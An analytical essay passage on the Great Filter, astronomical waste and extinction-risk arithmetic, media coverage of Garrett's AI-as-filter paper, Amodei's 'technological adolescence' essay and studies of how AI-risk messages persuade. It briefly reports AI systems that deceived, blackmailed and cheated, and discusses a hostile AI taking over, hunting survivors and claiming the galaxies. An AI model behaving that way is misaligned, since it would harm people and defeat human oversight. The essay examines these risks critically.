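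Advice to rush to build a superintelligence is dangerous if the filter is early. Suppose that rushing would then lower humanity's chance of a good future from 90 to 80 per cent. For someone who thinks the filter is 80 per cent likely to be early and 20 per cent likely to be late, this lowers the overall chance of a good future by 8 percentage points. To offset that loss, rushing would have to raise the chance by 40 points if the filter is late. A strategy that good would have saved many other civilisations, unless almost none of them had tried it.

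*Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News*, a post on GreaterWrong, gives a reason to put more weight on late filters. It proposes that we choose as if deciding for everyone in our position in every possible universe. Spending heavily on defences would help the universes with late filters and hurt those with early ones, where the money could have done more good elsewhere. But universes with late filters contain more people in our position, so the spending may be justified overall. Shulman's argument limits this case for spending, because if a million civilisations build the same defences and the empty sky allows for only about one success, nearly all of them spend the money without getting past the filter.

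All these calculations count only expansion as success. A civilisation that banned dangerous technologies and then lived quietly on its own planet for a million years would look the same to us as one that died out. The silence may therefore be evidence that civilisations with bans don't colonise the galaxy, but it is no evidence that bans fail to keep people alive. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive has much less reason to avoid the obvious strategies than someone who wants it to expand.

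### Astronomical waste

The number of stars within reach provides a different reason for caution, one that doesn't depend on what happened to other civilizations. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimates how much humanity loses while the energy of the stars goes unused. He considers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has about 10^13 stars. If people could live as computer simulations powered by starlight, humanity would lose about 10^38 potential lives for every century it delayed settling the supercluster. If only biological humans count, the loss is still about 100 trillion potential lives per second of delay.

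Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although these figures seem to be a reason to hurry. A delay of 10 million years would waste only 1 per cent of a billion-year future, whereas extinction would waste all of it. Since galaxies last for billions of years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He thinks a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total welfare, can simplify this to the rule of minimising existential risk.

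The calculation counts the absence of possible people as the same kind of loss as the death of actual people, a view many reject. Bostrom recognises that someone who cares only about people who already exist would give more weight to speed, since many of them would die during a long delay.

### How safe later centuries would have to be

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection that applies even if possible people matter as much as actual people. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he argues that people who think existential risk is very high have the least reason to think that reducing it now is astronomically valuable. Even if humanity survives this century, it will probably go extinct before settling the stars if the risk stays just as high.

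A simple model shows why. Let r1 be the risk of extinction this century and r the risk in each later century. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r1, this century and the next with probability (1 − r1)(1 − r), and so on. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of centuries that humanity survives:

(1 − r1) × [1 + (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + …] = (1 − r1)/r

If the risk is 20 per cent in every century, the expected number of centuries survived is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Cutting only this century's risk from 20 to 19 per cent raises that number to 4.05. The table shows the effect of the same cut if the risk is lower after this century.

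| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries survived | Centuries added by cutting this century's risk from 20 to 19 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 4 | 0.05 |
| 1 per cent | 80 | 1 |
| 0.1 per cent | 800 | 10 |
| One in a million | 800,000 | 10,000 |

If the risk never changes, removing all of this century's risk adds exactly one century, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also shortens the future we would gain by removing it.

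The model values all centuries equally, which seems unfair to Bostrom, because a civilisation spreading through space would grow. If settlement began at once and the value of each century grew as the cube of its number, like the volume of an expanding sphere, a constant risk of 20 per cent per century would give an expected total of about 2,400 times the value of the first century. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add about 30 times that value. Both figures are large, but far below 10^38.

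The stakes are astronomical only if humanity is living through a short dangerous period, after which the risk falls to almost nothing and stays there. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred chance of lasting a billion years, or 10 million centuries, the average risk per century could be no higher than about one in two million. Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk weak. Spreading to other planets, for example, would help against asteroids but much less against a hostile AI.

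Some people who work on AI think that a superintelligence under human control could protect humanity from nearly every other danger. This is possible, but the superintelligence would have to prevent disasters for millions of years, including any that other superintelligences might cause. Nobody has evidence about how any machine would perform over such a period.

Defenders of high stakes can reply that they don't need to be confident that the later risk will be low. Even a 1 per cent chance that it is one in a million adds 100 centuries to the value of the one-point cut, compared with 0.05 if the risk stays at 20 per cent. This is a good reply to anyone who uses Thorstad's argument to dismiss the far future completely, but it makes the answer depend almost entirely on the probability that the later risk is that low, which nobody knows how to estimate. If that probability is one in a million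 instead of 1 per cent, it adds only 0.01 centuries, less than the 0.05 from the 20 per cent case.

### Late filters and large futures

People sometimes use the lack of visible alien civilisations to argue that humanity is in great danger, and the number of stars to argue that its future is enormously valuable. These arguments are compatible, but each is strongest under a different assumption about the Great Filter. If the filter is late and strong, almost no civilisation at our stage goes on to use the stars, so humanity probably won't either. If the filter is early, humanity may well have an enormous future, but the lack of visible civilisations is then not evidence that this future is in danger.

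Suppose humanity's chance of settling the stars is 50 per cent if the filter is early and one in 10 billion if it is late, and some policy would raise that chance by a tenth of its value in either case. The policy adds 5 percentage points if the filter is early and one in 100 billion if it is late. For someone who thinks the filter is 80 per cent likely to be early, the early-filter case accounts for all but about one part in 20 billion of the policy's expected benefit. There are so many stars that even the late-filter part might represent a huge number of lives. But someone who wants to maximise the expected size of the future should plan almost entirely as if the filter were early, and choose policies on direct evidence.

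A variant of the doomsday argument also bears on how much is at stake in our choices. Reducing Suffering uses the name "future fanaticism" for the view that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly more important than reducing suffering soon. This view implies that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live, which would be a remarkable coincidence if trillions of trillions of people are still to come. Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* examines the argument that we should therefore expect humanity to die out soon. He suggests that we could instead become much less confident that we can affect the long-run future. Both conclusions lower the expected stakes of our choices. People who reject the self-sampling assumption have less reason to accept the argument, but the argument is awkward for those who use anthropic reasoning to predict doom and then rely on a vast future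 to explain why preventing it matters.

### Whether someone else would use the stars

Bostrom's calculation also assumes that if humanity dies out, the stars will go unused. This is reasonable if we are alone in the observable universe, which Sandberg and colleagues consider not at all unlikely. In Hanson and colleagues' model, other expanding civilisations would reach our region within roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In that case, humanity's extinction would delay the use of these stars and change who uses them.

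How much this matters depends on how likely others are to settle the region and how well they would use it. If there is a 60 per cent chance that others would settle it, and their use of it would be half as good as ours, the expected loss from our extinction falls by 30 per cent. Even if both figures were 90 per cent, about a fifth of the loss would remain. The stakes would fall a thousandfold only if one were nearly certain both that others will come and that they will use the region as well as we would. Allowing for other civilisations therefore reduces the stakes much less than Thorstad's correction, which can reduce them by many orders of magnitude.

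These premises make more difference to comparisons between dangers. A disease that killed everyone would leave the galaxies open to any civilization that came later, whereas a hostile AI might claim them first and keep others out. With the figures of 60 per cent and one half, the disease would destroy 70 per cent of the region's potential value. An AI that expanded and created nothing of value would destroy all of it, a loss about 1.4 times as large.

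The AI might also create something valuable. If it were conscious, or created conscious beings with good lives, a utilitarian might count its civilisation as a partial replacement for ours. Most people would still object to killing everyone on Earth. This disagreement is about ethics and which machines can have experiences, and the size of the universe doesn't settle it.

### Space in recent work on AI

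*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, relies less on space. It argues that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Computing power for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the models were becoming about 10 times more efficient to run each year. Together, these trends would let developers run about 25 times as many AI researchers each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. If the trends continued after AI matched human researchers, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

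Institutions would struggle to keep up. If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. A race to grab resources beyond Earth is one of the problems that could arrive this quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting work now on the law of property claims in space, because some agreements may be possible only before anyone has a decisive lead.

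This use of space assumes that within decades somebody might be able to take valuable resources in space and keep them. It doesn't depend on the Great Filter, on aliens or on what happens in a billion years. We can check the assumption as launch costs, robotics and AI research develop. Space is also only one item on a list that includes new weapons, dictatorships sustained by AI, and the moral status of digital minds, and the other items would be just as pressing if nobody ever took resources in space.

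Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) makes much larger assumptions. He suggests that a "cosmic host" of very powerful beings may exist elsewhere, such as advanced civilisations, superintelligences or whoever might be running our world as a simulation, and that they may share norms. If they exist, we may have moral and selfish reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms, and it might be arrogant to insist that human values prevail no matter what.

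An empty sky doesn't refute the idea of a cosmic host, because the host could be too far away to see or outside the simulation. But for the same reason, nobody can find out what the host wants. It might want us to build a superintelligence quickly, slowly or not at all, and without evidence favoring one of these, its possible existence gives us no reason to change the pace. Bostrom's call for humility could still support the modest precaution of making an AI willing to cooperate with any other powerful agents it meets, if designers can do so without making it less safe for humans.

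### What people alive now have at stake

Reducing extinction risk would be valuable even if people never left the solar system. More than 8 billion people are alive today, so lowering the risk of human extinction this century by one percentage point would save more than 80 million lives in expectation. If a government valued each life at only a million dollars, that reduction would be worth over 80 trillion dollars, more than half of the world's annual output. Counting the ten billion or so people likely to be born over the next century would strengthen the case.

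The need to act before a catastrophe happens doesn't come from cosmology either. Bostrom points out in *Existential Risks* that ordinary risk management doesn't work for these dangers, because it relies on learning from mistakes, which is impossible after extinction. Garrett's call to regulate AI can rest on the dangers he describes, even if he is wrong about why we haven't detected alien civilizations.

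Many harms from AI would fall well short of extinction. In *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, the security expert Bruce Schneier writes that technology is making society's ups and downs more severe. These swings may not alter the long-term trend, but they "drastically affect all of us living in the short term". Such harms include fraud, new weapons and governments using AI to hold on to power, and people can judge policies on them by what happens over the next few years.

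The cosmic stakes do make a difference when a safety measure would itself do serious harm. Suppose that pausing AI development for ten years would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, so about 600 million would die during the pause. If AI would have saved one in ten of them, the pause would lead to 60 million additional deaths. Someone who counts only people alive today should still accept it if it reduces the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Bostrom's reasoning sets a much lower threshold, a millionth of a percentage point, because ten years is one part in 100 million of a billion-year future. People on both sides would support a pause that made humanity much safer and reject one that achieved nothing, but they would disagree about one that reduced the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. To defend that pause, Bostrom's side would need to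 answer Thorstad's argument about the centuries that follow.

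## The Great Filter as a way of thinking and of persuading

Someone can reject every inference from the absence of observed alien civilizations and still find the Great Filter useful as a source of questions. Even a false concept can be useful in this way, but only if it helps people notice things they would otherwise miss, does this better than simpler concepts would, and doesn't mislead them too often.

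### A question for survivors

Garrett defends the search for alien civilisations (SETI) partly by arguing that it "holds up a mirror to humanity", because thinking about how other civilisations might last or fail encourages us to think about where our own technology is taking us. It could do this even if there were no aliens.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used a similar idea in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay that Kahn (2026) described in Fortune as a 20,000-word warning. It opens with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*. An astronomer has detected the first signal from an alien civilisation, and an international panel is considering whether to send her to meet the aliens. When the panel asks what single question she would put to them, she answers, "how did you survive this technological adolescence without destroying yourself?"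 Amodei wishes we had the answer. Near the end of the essay, he imagines the same story on thousands of worlds, where a species survives industrialisation and nuclear weapons and then faces its hardest test when it builds machines that think.

The astronomer in the film is better off than we are, because she knows from the signal that at least one other civilisation has survived. The Great Filter argument starts from the fact that we have heard from nobody. Amodei is closer in mood to the film, and thinks our odds are good if we act decisively.

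In arguing that AI is worth worrying about, he points to AI systems that have deceived, blackmailed and cheated, and he rejects the idea that anyone can prove from first principles that AI will seek power. His case doesn't depend on the scene from *Contact*, and someone who had never heard of it could accept or dispute all of his points.

But the metaphor implies claims that the essay would need to argue for. Adolescence ends, so the word implies that the danger will pass once we grow up, which is the assumption that Thorstad finds weakly supported. Amodei also calls the rite of passage inevitable, and writes that stopping AI or even substantially slowing it is "fundamentally untenable". His reasons are that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, that the technology is worth trillions of dollars a year, and that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. People can check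 and dispute those reasons. Picturing thousands of worlds passing through the same stage adds no evidence for them, though it may make them feel like a law of nature.

### What the concept helps people notice

A filter has to stop societies that differ in almost every way, so anyone looking for one has to ask which causes don't depend on local circumstances. This is a good habit for thinking about AI. Suppose a company releases a dangerous system and people blame its reckless chief executive. Someone used to thinking about filters would ask whether a cautious executive would have done the same. If the first company to release a system wins most of the customers, replacing the executive will achieve little, and a remedy has to change the incentive to release first.

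The habit is less useful for deciding which dangers matter most. Two governments may distrust each other because of a past war between them. That distrust couldn't explain why other planets are silent, but it could still start a nuclear war on Earth.

The concept also makes people distinguish extinction from replacement by machines. Anyone who explains an empty sky with AI has to say what the AI does after its makers are dead, and many accounts of AI catastrophe stop before that point. The distinction matters for defence too, because people hiding in a refuge might outlast an epidemic, but a hostile AI could search for them.

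Finally, the Great Filter leads people to consider longer periods. A risk of 1 per cent per century seems tolerable to someone thinking about their grandchildren. If it continues for a hundred centuries, the chance of survival is 37 per cent. Over such a period, a safeguard that every generation has to renew looks much weaker than one that removes the danger.

The most memorable danger may not be the most important one. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a scholar in the arts and humanities says that Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make superintelligence easy to discuss by telling wonderful stories about it, but that the greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

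### Whether plainer concepts do the same work

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, comes closest to replacing the filter. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far we have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, he imagines a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon from simple materials. According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at stopping individuals from doing great harm and at getting governments to cooperate.

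The vulnerable world hypothesis raises the same question as the Great Filter about causes that would act on very different societies, but people can look for the answer by investigating how many people could misuse a technology, how much damage each could do, and whether anybody could stop them in time. The hypothesis doesn't depend on what astronomers find, so an early filter wouldn't weaken it. It is less concerned with what becomes of the machines, because a technology counts as a black ball whether or not anything outlives the civilisation. It can also lead people towards a dangerous remedy, since stopping every possible terrorist would take a great deal of surveillance. Amodei warns that an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state.

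In the fossil record, a typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which corresponds to a one in 10,000 chance of extinction per century. Carlsmith's first estimate for AI, 5 per cent by 2070, is about a thousand times the mammal rate for the same half-century, although he was estimating existential catastrophe, which some people might survive. The comparison doesn't refute his estimate, because no other mammal has built AI, but it shows how much of the estimate has to come from direct evidence about AI. A base rate taken from species without technology doesn't measure the risk of replacement by machines.

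Nuclear near-misses are more concrete. In November 1979, American warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. These incidents show how machines can mislead people who have only minutes to decide, which is close to Garrett's worry about AI in weapons. They also suggest remedies, such as requiring a second, independent sensor or keeping a person between the warning and the launch. But no near-miss has led to war, so nobody knows how close any of them came. They also involve only one species and fairly simple machines, which makes them a poor guide to an AI with goals of its own.

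Near-misses have another advantage in persuasion. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) try to explain why the 1983 film *The Day After* changed opinions about nuclear war, although nobody had experienced one. They think it worked because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many viewers remembered the Second World War. Audiences have no such memories of an AI takeover or the end of an alien civilisation.

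Together, these plainer concepts give someone choosing a policy most of the help that the filter does, and they rely on facts that people can check. The filter is still the best prompt for asking what an AI would do after a takeover, but anyone who has thought of that question can discuss it without mentioning aliens.

### Fatalism and borrowed authority

The video channel Kurzgesagt introduced its animation about the Great Filter by warning that the existence of other intelligent beings would probably mean "our days are numbered and doom is certain". Broadsheet.ie's *Animation* (2018) quotes the line and tells readers to calm down because it is only a theory. The warning also equates every late filter with extinction, when civilisations might simply stay at home.

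Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable both false and self-fulfilling. It could be self-fulfilling because people who are sure that no precaution will work have no reason to take any. Garrett wants people to take precautions, but he writes that regulating AI will be "very difficult, if not impossible to achieve", and then that the survival of consciousness in the universe may depend on strict global regulation. A reader who believes both might well give up.

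Readers can also easily mistake an astronomer's authority on astronomy for authority on AI. Garrett's expertise in radio telescopes is a good reason to believe him when he writes that present surveys could easily have missed a handful of civilisations, but it is no reason to trust him more than anyone else about whether a superintelligence would kill its makers. Pogled.info's *Технологичният филтър*, a Bulgarian article, credits him with a mathematical framework in which civilisations that develop autonomous computing probably last less than 200 years, but that lifetime is a number he put into his formula, not a result he got from it.

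Cosmic language can also make a warning easier to dismiss. Amodei thinks that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices on AI risk put people off by sounding like religion or science fiction, which contributed to a backlash. *Big bang, low bar* quotes critics in the Washington Post who said that claims about existential risk from AI "sound closer to a religion than research". Amodei also names a section of his essay after a line from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so he evidently thinks a little science fiction does no harm. He may be right, provided that readers can tell such references from the argument. Someone who hears that AI risk explains why we see no signs of alien civilizations may reject both the explanation and the risk, although the main arguments for AI risk don't need that explanation.

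### How Garrett's question became an answer

Garrett phrased the title of his June 2024 paper in *Acta Astronautica* as a question, and he wrote in the abstract that the study "examines the hypothesis" that AI could be a Great Filter. He claims only that a civilization lifetime of 100 to 200 years is consistent with the silence.

He was bolder in an article for The Conversation, which Phys.org republished in May 2024 as *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact with alien civilizations*. There he writes that he believes superintelligence could be such a filter, and he shortens the typical lifetime of a civilization to perhaps less than 100 years. He says this is roughly the time between 1960, when humans became able to send and receive signals between the stars, and 2040, when he expects superintelligence. This 80-year gap comes from a single planet, and one of the two dates is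 a forecast.

The article also changes what the filter is. Garrett mentions in the paper that it might be the rarity of life's origin, but in the article he describes it as a set of hurdles that stop civilisations from becoming spacefaring. International Business Times UK's *The UFO 'Great Filter' Theory Sparks Fears*, which doesn't mention Garrett, goes further and presents the filter as the theory that civilisations destroy themselves. This may do more damage than any exaggerated number, because if readers never learn that the filter could lie in the past, an empty sky will seem to mean that everyone else has died.

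Headline writers turned Garrett's estimate into a deadline for humanity. BroBible quotes his sentence about examining a hypothesis, but under the headline *Scientist Gives Humans Less Than 200 Years*. IFLScience announced in a headline that the filter "is nearly upon us". Garrett's figure is how long a civilisation typically transmits, and he dates the start of our own transmissions to 1960, so even if the figure were right, it wouldn't give us another 200 years.

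Other outlets were more careful. The Debrief's *Artificial Superintelligence Could Doom Humanity and Explain We Haven’t Found Alien Civilizations* calls the idea a bold hypothesis. ScienceAlert, reprinting a report from Universe Today, keeps the condition "if Garrett is correct", though it also refers to a "200-year constraint". Advanced Science News' *Could AI be the reason we haven’t encountered alien civilizations?* presents the idea as a thought experiment that might help us think about our future. It does so by replacing "SETI" with "[this thought experiment]" in a quotation from Garrett, which gives his argument the credit he gave to a whole field of research.

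In an undated blog post, gcoleman86 leaves out the conditions. He or she calls the paper's title a statement, although it ends in a question mark, and writes that "Garrett's answer is yes". The post lists Garrett's university chair, his directorship of an observatory and the paper's peer review. gcoleman86 then claims that every civilisation that built what we are building has fallen permanently silent, and that the silence "is not a mystery. It is a record." A record would need some trace of those civilisations, but the sky would look the same if none of them had ever existed.

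Garrett himself seems to prefer another explanation. In *Science or just fiction*, an undated University of Manchester interview, he says his favourite theory is that much older civilisations exist but our "stone age technology" cannot detect them. If that is right, we don't need a filter to explain the silence.

Something similar has happened to Amodei's use of *Contact*. On the podcast The Deepdive, one host remembers the astronomer asking the aliens her question, though she is speaking to the panel. The other says the line implies that technological adolescence is "a filter", a test that most species probably fail. Amodei imagines many species facing the test but gives no failure rate, and the only aliens anyone has heard from in the film had passed it.

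These examples show that claims can become more confident as people repeat them, but not how often this happens. Someone would have to collect all the coverage of the paper to find out whether the bold versions outnumber the careful ones, and which versions people read.

### What warnings do to an audience

Critics often say that talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology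 and gender.

Participants each saw five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

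The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's. The adjusted p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses at once. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

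| Study | Rating of immediate harms | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Impact, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| 2 | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Capability, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Capability, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| 3 | Impact, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Likelihood, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The only clear change was an increase. The fall in perceived impact in the second study narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third study. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they saw.

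This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. People rating their concerns can also worry more about one thing without worrying less about another, while a legislature with limited time for AI or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Hoes states the result more cautiously than her paper's title does. According to the University of Zurich, she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

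In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 people in the United States, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

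The method gives only relative scores, so last place doesn't mean the messages had no effect. The team, which includes people from campaigning organisations, wants to mobilise the public and had argued for everyday themes before presenting the test. But they take extinction risk seriously, so they had no obvious motive to make it look unpersuasive. They explain the result partly by people's reluctance to think about death and their difficulty relating to dangers that nobody they know has experienced.

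Neither team tested messages about the Great Filter, so their results apply to them only indirectly. If Trippenbach and colleagues are right about why extinction messages fail, adding dead alien civilisations should make them fail more badly, because those are even further from anyone's life. On the other hand, a mystery about aliens might hold the attention of people who would ignore an ordinary warning about AI. Swoboda and colleagues think some distraction is possible if a message is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down current harms. A message about the filter will usually meet the first two conditions, and its writer decides whether it meets the third.

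Researchers could test directly, and fairly cheaply, how the Great Filter affects people's responses to warnings about AI. They could give one group a plain warning, a second group the same warning with the claim that AI may explain why we see no signs of other civilisations, and a third the warning with a story about a nuclear false alarm. They could then measure concern and ask whether people thought anything could be done, whether they would support a particular law, and whether they believed that astronomers had found evidence of civilisations that AI had destroyed.
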